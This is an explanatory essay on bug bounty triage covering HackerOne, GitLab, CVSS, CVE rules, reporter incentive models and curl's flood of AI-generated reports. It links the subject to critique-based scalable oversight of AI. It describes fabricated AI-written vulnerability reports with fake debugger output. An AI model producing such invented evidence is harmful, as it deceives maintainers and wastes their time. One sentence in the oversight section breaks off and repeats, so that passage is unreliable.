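# Bug bounty triage and what it shows about judging reports of flaws

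## How a reported software flaw is judged, and what that has to do with overseeing AI

A bug bounty is a programme through which a company or software project pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its software. Google, Microsoft and Facebook run their own. Many smaller organisations use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme and can also supply people to read the reports. The outsider sends a flaw report, which is a claim, with supporting material, that a piece of software has a security flaw. In triage, a person or system called the triager then decides whether the claim is true, new and covered by the programme, and how serious the flaw is.

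How a report is judged affects how much the reporter is paid. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected payouts on HackerOne in the winter of 2018–19. Across the 3,000 most recently disclosed reports, a low-severity flaw earned $225 on average, a medium one $786, a high one $2,610 and a critical one $7,924. Reporters therefore gain when their reports are accepted, and gain more when the flaw is judged severe. The triager has a reason to reject reports or rate them as less severe, since the vendor has to pay for each accepted report and spend engineering time on it. Bounty programmes have thus built up years of records on how well anyone can judge a criticism of complicated work when the critic has a stake in the verdict and nobody can check the whole work. People who want to supervise advanced AI face the same problem.

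### One report, from submission to reward

The code-hosting company GitLab publishes its unusually detailed staff instructions for handling bounty reports. Suppose a researcher reports that any logged-in GitLab user can read file names in a private project. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's triage team first tries to validate the report. If the steps are unclear, the team asks the researcher for more information, and a report that goes unanswered for 30 days closes automatically. A validated report moves to a GitLab security engineer. The guiding principle at that stage is "trust but verify", but according to the instructions, the engineers usually trust HackerOne's validation and do not necessarily repeat it.

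The engineer checks whether the flaw is in scope, meaning on the published list of products and flaw types that the programme pays for, and then searches earlier reports and GitLab's issue tracker for duplicates. Next, the engineer tries to reproduce the flaw. A good report contains a reproducer (also called a proof of concept), which is code or a list of steps that triggers the flaw. GitLab tells its engineers to build their own test of the flaw instead of running the reporter's version, which could be malicious. Ideally, someone in security reproduces the flaw before the developers of the affected feature are told about it.

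Then the engineer grades severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, by filling in eight values. Four describe how hard the attack is: from where an attacker can launch it, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. One records whether the damage crosses into parts of the system under a different security authority. The last three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns the eight values into a score from 0 to 10, where 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and anything above that critical. Judgement therefore enters only in choosing the eight values. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that one misread value can move a score into a different severity band. In the invented file-name leak, an easy attack by an ordinary user with a small loss of confidentiality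 scores 4.3, which is medium. If the engineer decides that the attack is complex, the score drops to 3.1, which is low, and at the average prices above the reporter receives $561 less.

The reward depends mostly on severity. At GitLab, one colleague must approve the payment for a low or medium flaw, and two must approve it for a high or critical one. The company pays part of the larger bounties at triage and the rest when the fix ships, and it accepts that it will sometimes find out later that it overpaid. Low and medium reports now skip some of this process. After HackerOne's team scores them, software files them with the product team. An engineer is still responsible for checking the score, and staff label reports that turn out to be wrong as "false positive".

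When the work is done, the report gets one of five verdicts. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the verdicts and assigns each one points that count toward the reporter's public reputation.

| Verdict | Meaning | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vulnerability was real and the vendor has dealt with it | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action, often because it is out of scope or the vendor accepts the risk | 0 |
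| Duplicate | Someone reported the issue earlier, or the vendor already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original's verdict |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no security consequence | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

The "informative" label is awkward because it covers true observations that nobody intends to act on, real flaws in products outside the programme, and reports whose senders stopped answering. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count resolved reports as valid and informative ones as invalid when they ask AI models to sort them, which is reasonable but not the only option. A duplicate may also describe a real vulnerability. Anyone comparing the confirmed rates of two programmes (the share of submitted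 reports that the receiving team accepts as vulnerabilities) needs to know how each counts informative reports and duplicates.

A triager can wrongly accept a report of a flaw that isn't real or doesn't affect security, or wrongly reject a report of one that is real and matters. Wrong acceptances tend to come to light because a developer tries to fix the flaw and finds nothing to fix. A wrong rejection goes unnoticed until somebody else finds the same flaw. If a new report shows that GitLab's staff wrongly closed an older one, they reopen the old report and also thank the second reporter for bringing the flaw up again by paying them $100 if it is low-severity, with larger payments for more severe flaws.

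### What a CVE number certifies

Many confirmed vulnerabilities also receive a CVE number, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. The number lets people patching or discussing a flaw know that they mean the same one. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The organisations authorised to assign the numbers include software suppliers (for their own products), open-source projects, national response teams, research groups and bounty platforms.

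A CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw is real, though people often cite it as proof. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, but an authority needs only "reasonable evidence" to assign a number. If it cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should err on the side of assigning one. The supplier usually gets the first chance to decide, and when a supplier declares that a vulnerability exists, the other authorities should agree. An authority can later reject a record because there was no vulnerability, or mark it as disputed.

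The count of CVEs also doesn't equal the count of flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record a discussion of entries that bundle several distinct vulnerabilities under one number, and a plan to make the one-per-number principle a requirement instead of a recommendation. Other real flaws have no number. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, traced how a flaw moves from a report through the maintainer's review and fix to a public advisory, a CVE number and the US National Vulnerability Database, from which warnings reach other projects that use the code. Of the 4,033 disclosed bounty reports they studied, 2,386 had no CVE number, and they concluded that missing or late numbers left dependent projects without timely notice of updates they needed. A CVE number is decent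 evidence that a competent body took a report seriously, but it is a poor measure of whether triage got the answer right, because numbers are assigned too loosely and many real flaws lack one.

### Critiques of critiques

Researchers in AI safety use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. One proposal, called critique-of-critique oversight here, is to have people or other AI systems judge criticisms of the work instead of the work itself, and then judge those judgements. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and since a critique is also something produced, checking a critique should be easier than writing it. For example, a long mathematical proof is hard to read in full, but assessing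 a critique of it is more manageable because the critic has already picked out the key steps. They suggest that the same relation holds at the next level up and the levels above that, much as a manager evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through every detail.

Bug bounty triage has the same levels. The software is the work, which is far too large for anyone to inspect completely, and a flaw report is a critique of it. Triage is a judgment of that critique, and an appeal by the reporter or a public dispute over a CVE record is a judgment of the triage. The match is not exact, because in Wen and colleagues' scheme each critic compares two pieces of work and then gives its own answer to the original question, whereas a triager rules on a single report. Their scheme also gives the critic no reward for being believed, so bounty records can supply evidence about that incentive.

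The argument that judging a critique is the easier job depends on the critique having found the right place to look. An honest flaw report does this. It names a function and an input, and the triager can try them in an afternoon without having understood the other million lines. A false report names a place as well, and there the saving can vanish, since the triager must now establish that nothing is wrong, possibly against an argument that never quite states its premises. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of AI-written reports, describes this burden: analysts have to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026)

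The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes how analysts have to rebuild or refute the unstated reasoning behind each claim.

The upper level of review, where someone judges the triage, is more limited than the lower ones. According to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, a reporter who disputes a verdict can ask a team of former security analysts to review it, and that review can correct errors that triage missed. But HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* restricts the service to reports closed within the past three months and to reporters whose "signal", the average reputation earned per report, is above zero. By that definition, if a triager wrongly closes a newcomer's only report as not applicable, the newcomer has a signal of −5 and cannot appeal. GitLab's support staff offer no other route, because GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report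 disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* has them send such complaints back to the HackerOne thread.

The CVE system gives reporters another route. The CVE Program's undated *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a vendor and a second numbering authority, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a flaw was a vulnerability. The second authority eventually published the record itself.

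### Why the share of invalid reports measures the reporters

Suppose a team rejects 90 of every 100 reports. It may be discarding rubbish accurately, or it may be throwing away real vulnerabilities, and the 90 alone cannot settle which. Let p be the share of incoming reports that are truly valid, a the share of valid reports that the triager accepts, and b the share of invalid reports that the triager turns away. Then:

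confirmed rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The programme observes only the confirmed rate, on the left-hand side. If p falls because more people send careless reports, that rate falls too, even if the triager's skill hasn't changed. Triagers with very different skill can also produce the same rate. If 15% of reports are valid, a triager who correctly judges 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones accepts 22% of the total, the same share as someone who accepts 22 in every 100 at random.

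Telling them apart requires a check that doesn't depend on the verdicts themselves. Reproducing the flaw is the best check against invented reports, because a crash does not depend on how well the reporter writes. It is less useful for judging whether the behaviour matters for security, and a failed attempt does not prove the flaw absent. GitLab notes, for example, that some vulnerabilities appear only under certain versions of the programming language Ruby. If attackers later exploit a rejected flaw, that proves the rejection was wrong, but only after the harm is done, and years without an attack do not show that a rejection was right. A second review helps to the extent that the second reviewer forms an opinion independently of the first.

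Agreement between judges is easy to measure, and on severity it is poor. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users rate common types of flaw and found inconsistent answers on several of the eight values. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than before. The problem lay more in the scoring system than in the raters' experience. Two assessors can also disagree and both be right. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a single CVE that covers both a difficult attack and an easy one, so each assessor may score a different attack. These results concern severity, and people may agree more on whether a flaw exists.

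Zheng and colleagues compared similar reports that had received different verdicts on validity and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to fare better. Perhaps experienced reporters supply better evidence that a comparison of texts misses. If not, triagers are basing their verdicts partly on who submitted the report.

### What an acceptance is worth

Even a triager of known accuracy produces acceptances of varying worth, depending on what arrives. The share of accepted reports that are truly valid, which statisticians call precision, is:

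precision = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b))

Suppose a triager correctly judges 90% of valid reports and 90% of invalid ones. If 150 of 1,000 reports are valid, the triager accepts 135 valid reports and 85 invalid ones, so 61% of the acceptances are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are valid, the same triager accepts 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, so only 32% of the acceptances are correct. At the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, the share of reports confirmed as valid has fallen over a similar range.

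To bring precision back to 90% at the lower base rate, the triager would have to reject about 99.5% of invalid reports while still accepting 90% of the valid ones. A second triager of the original quality, rereading only the 140 accepted reports, would raise precision from 32% to 81% if the two make mistakes independently. If the same persuasive paragraph fools both, the second reading adds little. Even when the second reading works, the two triagers together miss between nine and ten of the 50 real vulnerabilities, whereas one triager missed five.

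Wrong rejections are harder to find when valid reports are rarer. In the first case, 15 of the 780 rejected reports describe real vulnerabilities, so an auditor rereading rejected reports at random would find one in every 52 on average. In the second, five of 860 do, or one in 172.

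## HackerOne and Bugcrowd before AI: why reporters did not check their own findings

Bug bounty programs rejected most flaw reports long before language models could write them. Bugcrowd opened in 2012, HackerOne received its first report in late 2013, and by 2016 both had published figures on how many reports their customers rejected. The figures are rough and hard to compare, but it is clearer why so many people sent unchecked reports. Researchers explained it at the time with a simple economic model.

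### What the early figures counted

Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) covers 37,227 submissions to 166 programmes from January 2013 to June 2015. Bugcrowd called a submission invalid if it was out of scope or if nobody could reproduce the flaw. In public programmes, which anyone could enter, 34.5% of submissions were invalid, 39.5% were duplicates and 18% were valid. In invitation-only programmes, which admitted reporters with a good record, 26.3% were invalid and 36.1% were valid.

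*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, states that 54% of reports to HackerOne were invalid before the platform's 2015 measures and around 25% afterwards. HackerOne's own posts give similar figures. *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, from July 2015, classes a report as "clear signal" if it was closed as resolved, and as "nominal signal" if it described something the vendor won't fix or duplicated a resolved issue. Reports closed as not applicable or spam, and duplicates of those, are invalid. In the earliest period, 14% of reports were clear signal and 33% nominal, which leaves 53% invalid. By March 2016, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, 28% of reports were closed as not applicable or spam.

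HackerOne also compared itself with three companies that ran their own programmes, where the valid share was 4% (GitHub), 5% (Facebook) and 7% (Google). These figures measure something narrower than the platforms' figures, which were all far higher. GitHub (2015) received 1,920 submissions in its programme's first year and fixed 73 previously unknown vulnerabilities, or 4%. It also found that 869 submissions, or 45%, "warranted further review". That is close to the 47% HackerOne got by adding clear and nominal signal, though the two categories are not the same. Facebook's figure counts only valid reports that were eligible for a reward, which made up 687 of 14,763 submissions according to The Next Web's *Facebook paid 330 security researchers $1.5M in 2013* (2014).

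Google's 7% is harder to establish. Google's *About This Section* says that about 90% of submissions have little or no practical significance for security, which would leave 10%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) also explains that one report to Google can lead its engineers to several separate bugs, while most reports lead to none. Dividing bugs by reports therefore gives a different number from dividing valid reports by all reports.

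Even a single platform's figures depend on who is counting and when. Bugcrowd published new totals a year after its first report. eWeek's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* (2016) lists 32,437 submissions up to March 2015, of which 14,857 (46%) were invalid and 5,094 were valid. The first report had counted 7,958 valid submissions up to June 2015. If both counts used the same categories, 60% of the submissions in the three months between them would have been valid. That is hard to believe, so Bugcrowd had probably changed its categories. The first report had a separate group of "ignored" submissions, and the later totals have none.

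These figures record only the recipients' decisions. Still, everyone who published numbers found that most submissions led to no new fix, and this remained true at Facebook over time. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2021), counted more than 150,000 reports and just over 7,800 bounties since 2011, about 5%. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) gives nearly 600 awards for nearly 10,000 reports, about 6%.

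### What was wrong with the reports

In 2021 researchers studied why programmes on HackerOne had rejected the invalid reports that were public. The most common reason was that the report was out of scope, followed by false positives, where the claimed flaw is absent or harmless. The researchers then read programmes' policy pages on two large platforms to see how they define scope. Vulnerability type was the most important feature of out-of-scope reports. The researchers listed the nine types that programmes most often exclude and suggested using the list to filter reports automatically. Zheng and colleagues point out that this work focuses on scope and includes no valid reports, so it cannot show how valid and invalid reports differ.

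An out-of-scope report can still be accurate. Many of the reports that the platforms called invalid may have correctly described things the vendor had said it would not pay for. The early percentages therefore overstate how often reporters were wrong about the software, but not how rarely they checked, because scope is the easiest thing to check and takes only a few minutes with the programme's policy page. Some reporters probably never opened the page, and others may have read it and hoped for an exception.

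False positives often came from automated scanners. Google's *Verify the output of the tools* describes a scanner that reported an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on a database, in a PHP script on YouTube. YouTube does not use PHP, and the address did not exist. The reporter had written at length about the dangers of SQL flaws without visiting the page. Google received more than 80 reports of SQL injection in 2014 and gave no reward or credit for any.

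Bugcrowd's most prolific reporter sent 1,094 reports in about 16 months. Programmes accepted 4% of them, and triagers had to deal with the other thousand or so. The average reward was $20.54 per valid report, or roughly $900 in total. Bugcrowd suspected that this person cared more about the number of submissions than about money, which is possible, since they also collected 120 entries in programmes' halls of fame. But $900 is also a decent return if each report takes a minute or two to send.

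### Reputation, signal and the rate limit

HackerOne blamed the problem on a minority of reporters who sent in doubtful findings and hoped to get lucky. It called this a tragedy of the commons because a bad report does its sender little harm, while triagers lose time and everyone else waits longer. In October 2014 it began scoring reporters. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, every reporter starts with 100 points, gains or loses some with each verdict, and cannot fall below zero. By the end of 2015, a paid report also brought between 10 and 50 extra points, depending on how the bounty compared with the programme's average.

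Those extra points undid much of the penalty. Suppose one in five of a reporter's suspicions is right. A reporter who sends five of them unchecked gains 7 points for the real flaw and loses 5 for each of the other four, a net loss of 13. But if the real flaw earns a somewhat above-average bounty, worth another 25 points, the reporter comes out 12 points ahead and could keep gaining points this way.

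In *Expanding Reputation*, HackerOne conceded that its reputation score sometimes hid the difference between quality and quantity, and introduced signal, the average reputation earned per report. Signal leaves out the bounty bonus and duplicate reports, and HackerOne calculated it only for people with more than three closed reports. In HackerOne's example, Alice and Bob both have a reputation of 241, but Alice's signal is 4.12 and Bob's is 1.35. If all their reports were closed as either resolved or not applicable, about 76% of Alice's and 53% of Bob's were valid.

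HackerOne used these scores to restrict reporting. Three months after introducing reputation, it added a rate limit, which capped how many reports a low-reputation reporter could send in a given period. In March 2016 it added the signal requirement, which lets a programme demand a minimum signal at one of four settings, from none to strict. Reporters below the minimum get a few trial reports, so that someone with a poor record can still report an important flaw. Under the current version, described in HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, signal covers only the past 365 days, and a reporter gets one small allowance of trial reports to use across all the programmes whose minimum they miss. GitHub (2026) adopted the signal requirement for its public programme in July 2026 to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports.

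The share of reports on HackerOne that were invalid fell from 53% to 39% after reputation was introduced, and then to 36% after the rate limit. Laszka and colleagues attribute the later drop, to around 25%, to the signal requirement and the rate limit together. But the share was already down to 28% according to the post that announced the signal requirement, so nearly all of the improvement came before that requirement.

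Some of the fall in invalid reports may have come from a change in the mix of programmes rather than from reporters taking more care. In July 2015, invalid reports made up 47% of the total in HackerOne's public programmes and 15% in its invitation-only ones. The platform-wide figure was 36%, so about a third of reports went to invitation-only programmes. If that share had grown to three fifths by March 2016, the platform-wide figure would have fallen to 28% without any change in how carefully people worked. HackerOne did not say in its posts how the mix changed.

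HackerOne also reported that the top tenth of reporters by reputation found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. These figures partly reflect how reputation is calculated, since it is a tally of valid and invalid reports. They don't show whether a reporter's past record predicts if the next report will be valid, and *Introducing Reputation* warned that past performance was no guide to future results.

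In January 2018 the platform began paying its own staff to review reports that software had flagged, so someone other than the reporter did the checking. Russchen says in *Advanced triggers feature launches to further improve signal* that this cut noise by 30 to 40% for most customers.

### Why the best checking time is zero

Laszka and colleagues published their model in 2016. A reporter spends *t* hours looking for flaws and *v* hours checking what turned up. The search produces D(t) suspected flaws, and each extra hour of searching produces fewer than the last. A fixed share *r* of the suspected flaws is real. The reporter can check I(v) of them, starting with the easy ones, so checking also slows down as it goes on. After that, the reporter drops the suspicions that turned out false and sends everything else, including whatever is still unchecked. The programme receives:

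valid reports = r × D(t)

invalid reports = (1 − r) × (D(t) − I(v))

The programme pays a bounty for each valid report and nothing for an invalid one. If W is what an hour of the reporter's time is worth elsewhere, then:

reporter's gain = bounty × r × D(t) − W × (t + v)

The organisation gets a value V from each valid report, pays the bounty, and spends C on processing every report, good or bad:

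organisation's gain = (V − bounty) × valid reports − C × (valid reports + invalid reports)

The reporter's income depends on how many real flaws are in the pile, and checking does not add any. It only shows which suspicions are false, and the reporter loses nothing by sending those. Each hour of checking therefore lowers the reporter's gain by W, no matter how long they have searched, so the best amount of checking for them is zero. This holds for every reporter, however quickly they check, as long as checking takes some time.

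The organisation wants reporters to check their findings, because each false suspicion they drop saves it C. A higher bounty doesn't make them check. It encourages them to search longer, so they find more real flaws and more false ones in the same proportion. Evidence from Google is consistent with the increase in real flaws. In July 2024 Google raised rewards by up to 200% for the most serious flaws, and Wang and colleagues found that it then received more high-value bugs, from both veterans and newcomers. They counted bugs rather than reports, so their results don't show whether invalid reports also rose.

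### Three ways to make checking pay

Laszka and colleagues compare three rules. An accuracy threshold admits only reporters whose reports are valid often enough. HackerOne's signal requirement is one example, and another is the acceptance rate of at least 50% that Bugcrowd required for invitation-only programmes. A report-rate threshold caps the number of reports. The third rule, which they propose themselves and call a validation reward, changes the payment. It could be a bonus for accuracy, but the version they analyse raises bounties and charges the reporter a fee for each invalid report.

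Take a reporter with 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real. With no rule, all 100 go to the programme. Under an accuracy threshold, the reporter does the least checking that will satisfy it. For a threshold α above *r*, the share of suspicions to check is:

(α − r) ÷ (α × (1 − r))

With α at 50% and *r* at 20%, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. Of 100 suspicions, the reporter checks 75, finds 15 real flaws and drops the 60 false ones. The reporter sends the other 25 without checking them, and 5 of those are real and 20 are false. The programme receives 20 valid reports and 20 invalid ones.

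| Accuracy threshold | Suspicions checked | Valid reports sent | Invalid reports sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 25% | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| 50% | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 94 | 20 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The table makes the rule appear to have no downside because it holds the number of suspicions at 100. Suppose that a bounty is $200 and a check takes $30 worth of the reporter's time. The 20 real flaws bring in $4,000 and the 75 checks cost $2,250, which leaves $1,750 to pay for the search. A reporter who needs more than that will search less or stop, and the programme will miss real flaws that the reporter would have found.

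The rule can also waste effort overall. If a triager's check also costs $30, the programme saves $1,800 by not reading 60 false reports, but the reporter spends $2,250. The difference arises because the triager has to confirm the 15 real flaws again. In this example, moving the checking to reporters saves money overall only if their checks cost less than 80% of what a triager's do.

A cap on the number of reports works less predictably. If the cap is 40, a reporter with 100 suspicions can check 75 of them and send the same 40 reports as before. But the reporter could also stop searching at 40 suspicions and send them all unchecked, in which case 8 reports would be valid and 32 invalid. The choice depends on how much work searching and checking take, and the programme's staff can't see either.

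If a programme charges a fee for invalid reports, reporters compare the cost of a check with the fees it is likely to save them. Four in five suspicions are false, so a $30 check is worth making if the fee is above $37.50. If the fee equals the programme's cost of processing an invalid report, reporters will check whenever that saves time overall and otherwise leave checking to the triager. No single accuracy threshold does this for every reporter, because some check faster than others.

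To compare the rules, Laszka and colleagues chose illustrative numbers: a valid report is worth 10, processing any report costs 1, a unit of the reporter's time is worth 1, and a fifth of suspicions are real. Without any rule, the organisation does best with a bounty of 2.07. They then calculated how much each rule could improve on that result, first with identical reporters who are good at checking, and then with an additional group who start out checking at an eighth of the speed.

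| Rule | Organisation's gain, reporters all alike | Change in valid reports, reporters all alike | Organisation's gain, mixed reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | +70% | −24% | +31% |
| Report-rate threshold | +55% | −34% | +13% |
| Fee for invalid reports | +69% | −29% | +52% |

The paper does not give the changes in the number of valid reports, but its formulas imply large ones when the bounty is held at 2.07. Under the rule that helps the organisation most, it misses about a quarter of the real flaws it would otherwise have heard about, but still benefits overall because it has far fewer reports to read. That conclusion depends on V, the value of a real flaw. A project for which one missed vulnerability could be a disaster should set V far above 10, and might then prefer to read the invalid reports too.

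The accuracy threshold and the fee also work without being set precisely. The organisation gains the full 70% at a threshold of 74% and loses very little if the threshold is higher. Reporters begin to check once the fee passes about 0.06, a sixteenth of the cost of processing a report. (The paper prints 0.66, apparently a slip, since its chart of the fee ends at about 0.2.) The cap has to be close to the right value, and one that is too tight can leave the organisation worse off than having no rule. All three rules can drive reporters away if the bounty is low.

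The fee works best when reporters differ in how fast they can check their findings, because fast checkers can check a lot while slow ones check less and pay the fee for some of their mistakes. But the platforms of the time chose thresholds and caps, and some programmes tried deposits only later, along with bans and demands for proof.

### What the model assumes, and what cheap AI checking changes

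The model leaves out duplicate reports, which outnumbered invalid ones in Bugcrowd's public programmes. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so a reporter who stops to check may lose the bounty to someone who doesn't. That makes checking even less attractive than it is in the model.

It also assumes that the triager never errs. If triagers wrongly accept a tenth of invalid reports, the 80 false suspicions in the example earn eight bounties, or $1,600. A reporter who checks them and drops the false ones loses that money as well as the time spent checking. This assumption matters most for judging critiques in general, because a judge who can be fooled gives people a reason not to check whether they are right.

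In the model, reporters care only about money and time. Real reporters may also care about their reputation or about not wasting other people's time. HackerOne thought that the vast majority of its reporters consistently sent good reports, which the zero-checking result cannot explain. The result describes what the payment rule encourages, and some reporters check their findings without being paid to.

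If AI lowers the cost of a check from $30 to 50 cents, the 75 checks under the 50% threshold cost $37.50 instead of $2,250, and the rule no longer gives the reporter much reason to search less. A fee of 63 cents would then be enough to make checking worthwhile. With no penalty, the reporter still does best by not checking, because each check costs 50 cents and earns nothing. The reporter would be indifferent only if checking were free, and then even a slight concern for reputation would be enough reason to check.

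The same tools also make searching easier. In the model, if a reporter faces no penalty and can find ten times as many suspected flaws for the same effort, with the same share of them real, the reporter sends ten times as many invalid reports. Easier checking therefore counteracts this increase only where some rule makes people check.

The model also assumes that a check always gives the right answer, and an AI check may not. Suppose the reporter runs all 100 suspicions through a tool that is right 90% of the time, for both real and false flaws, and sends whatever it approves. The programme gets 18 valid reports and 8 invalid ones, so the reporter's accuracy is 69%, well above a 50% threshold. The tool marks the other two real flaws as false, so the reporter doesn't send them and the programme has no record of them.

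## The curl project: its security reports from 2019 to 2026

Laszka and colleagues concluded in 2016 that a reporter who loses nothing by sending a false report has no reason to check it first. The curl project has since dealt with such reporters at a time when they could also have an AI model write their reports.

Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. People run it as a command-line tool, and thousands of other programs contain its library, libcurl. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that curl has about 180,000 lines of code and up to 30 billion installations. The installation figure is an estimate by Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project. He is one of seven people on its security team, which publishes every HackerOne report after closing it, whether the report was right or wrong. Most of the totals come from Stenberg's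 blog and weekly newsletter, so a confirmed rate at curl means the share of reports that he and his colleagues accepted.

### A bounty that worked for about five years

Curl's bug bounty opened on HackerOne in April 2019, with rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The curl team therefore saved no money by rejecting a report or lowering its severity rating, though it had to spend time on every report.

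By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 64 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%) and 77 reports that mostly described ordinary bugs (19%). The remaining 66% described neither. He did not mind those much at the time because he could dismiss them about as quickly as crude spam. They came from people who had searched the code for suspicious patterns or run a scanner.

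The decline began in the second half of 2024. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of 2025 submissions were AI slop and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, his January 2026 announcement, put the confirmed rate since the start of 2025 at below 5%, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. In total, the bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each.

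Obvious slop cannot explain the whole fall in the confirmed rate. If a fifth of reports are slop and 15% of the others are valid, the rate is still 12%. For it to drop to 5%, only about 6% of the others can have been valid. Stenberg had noticed that the other reports were getting worse too, and presumed that AI had misled their senders in less obvious ways. He also wondered whether people had already found the easy-to-find flaws in the first five years.

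Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When 15% of reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, the team handles nearly six other reports for each confirmed one. When 5% are confirmed, it handles 19 others, which by his estimate take between 28 and 228 hours. Some of his colleagues may have had only three hours a week for curl.

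### A fabricated report about HTTP/3

In May 2025 a HackerOne user sent curl a report that Stenberg later used as an example in his talks. It concerned HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers and web servers use, which carries many transfers, called streams, over one connection. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other. Curl would then call the same function repeatedly until it corrupted its own memory. This would at least crash curl, and it could let the server run its own code on the user's computer. The report rated the severity as high.

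The idea is reasonable, since circular references are a common cause of runaway programs. The report also had everything triagers ask for. It named the affected version, curl 8.13.0, and supplied a modification to an existing HTTP/3 server, a complete attack program and a script to run them. It listed commands for GDB, a debugger, followed by a crash message with a memory address and the name of the function that had crashed. One of the processor's registers supposedly held eight copies of the code for the letter A. The attack program sends long runs of that letter, so an experienced reader would take this as a sign that the attacker's data had reached a place where it could control curl. The report also included a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

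According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference in February 2026 that the function did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. The text contains other warning signs. The crash message appears under the heading "Expected Output", and the section on the memory dump gives conclusions but no dump. The modification to the server labels two versions of a file 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look less random than the identifiers the version-control program Git would have computed. The loop in the attack program opens 50 streams, although the comment above it gives the number as 100. Stream dependencies are also a feature of the older HTTP/2 that the final HTTP/3 standard dropped.

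A triager can expose the report quickly by searching for the function name. Searching curl's code takes seconds, but because the name begins with "ngtcp2", a careful triager would also search ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3. Testing the evidence takes far longer. The triager has to install the modified server, run the script and, when nothing happens, work out whether the claim is false or the setup is wrong. Stenberg said that he had been inexperienced with such reports and had wasted far too much time on this one, though he did not say how much. The team closed it as not applicable.

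An earlier false report was harder to refute because it described real code, so Stenberg had to check that the code was sound rather than search for a missing function. On 28 December 2023 a user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code, meaning that the program could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was neatly written and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow, then asked where it was. After several rounds of invented answers, he closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that worthless reports take more effort to handle when they are better made.

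### Why the disclosure box, bans and ridicule failed

Two days after the date on the HTTP/3 report, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted an announcement by Stenberg. Everyone who reported a flaw to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and anyone who said yes could expect questions to test whether they understood their report. The team would immediately ban people who sent slop. Stenberg added that curl had not yet received a valid report made with the help of AI.

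The disclosure box, which asked reporters whether they had used AI, worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. That was predictable, since only those who said yes got extra questions. The team could often guess from the style of a report that the answer was false, but couldn't prove it.

Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Losing reputation on HackerOne was no great threat either, because its scores affect people who expect to use the same account again, and few of curl's reporters do. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg says most reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, often under a pseudonym.

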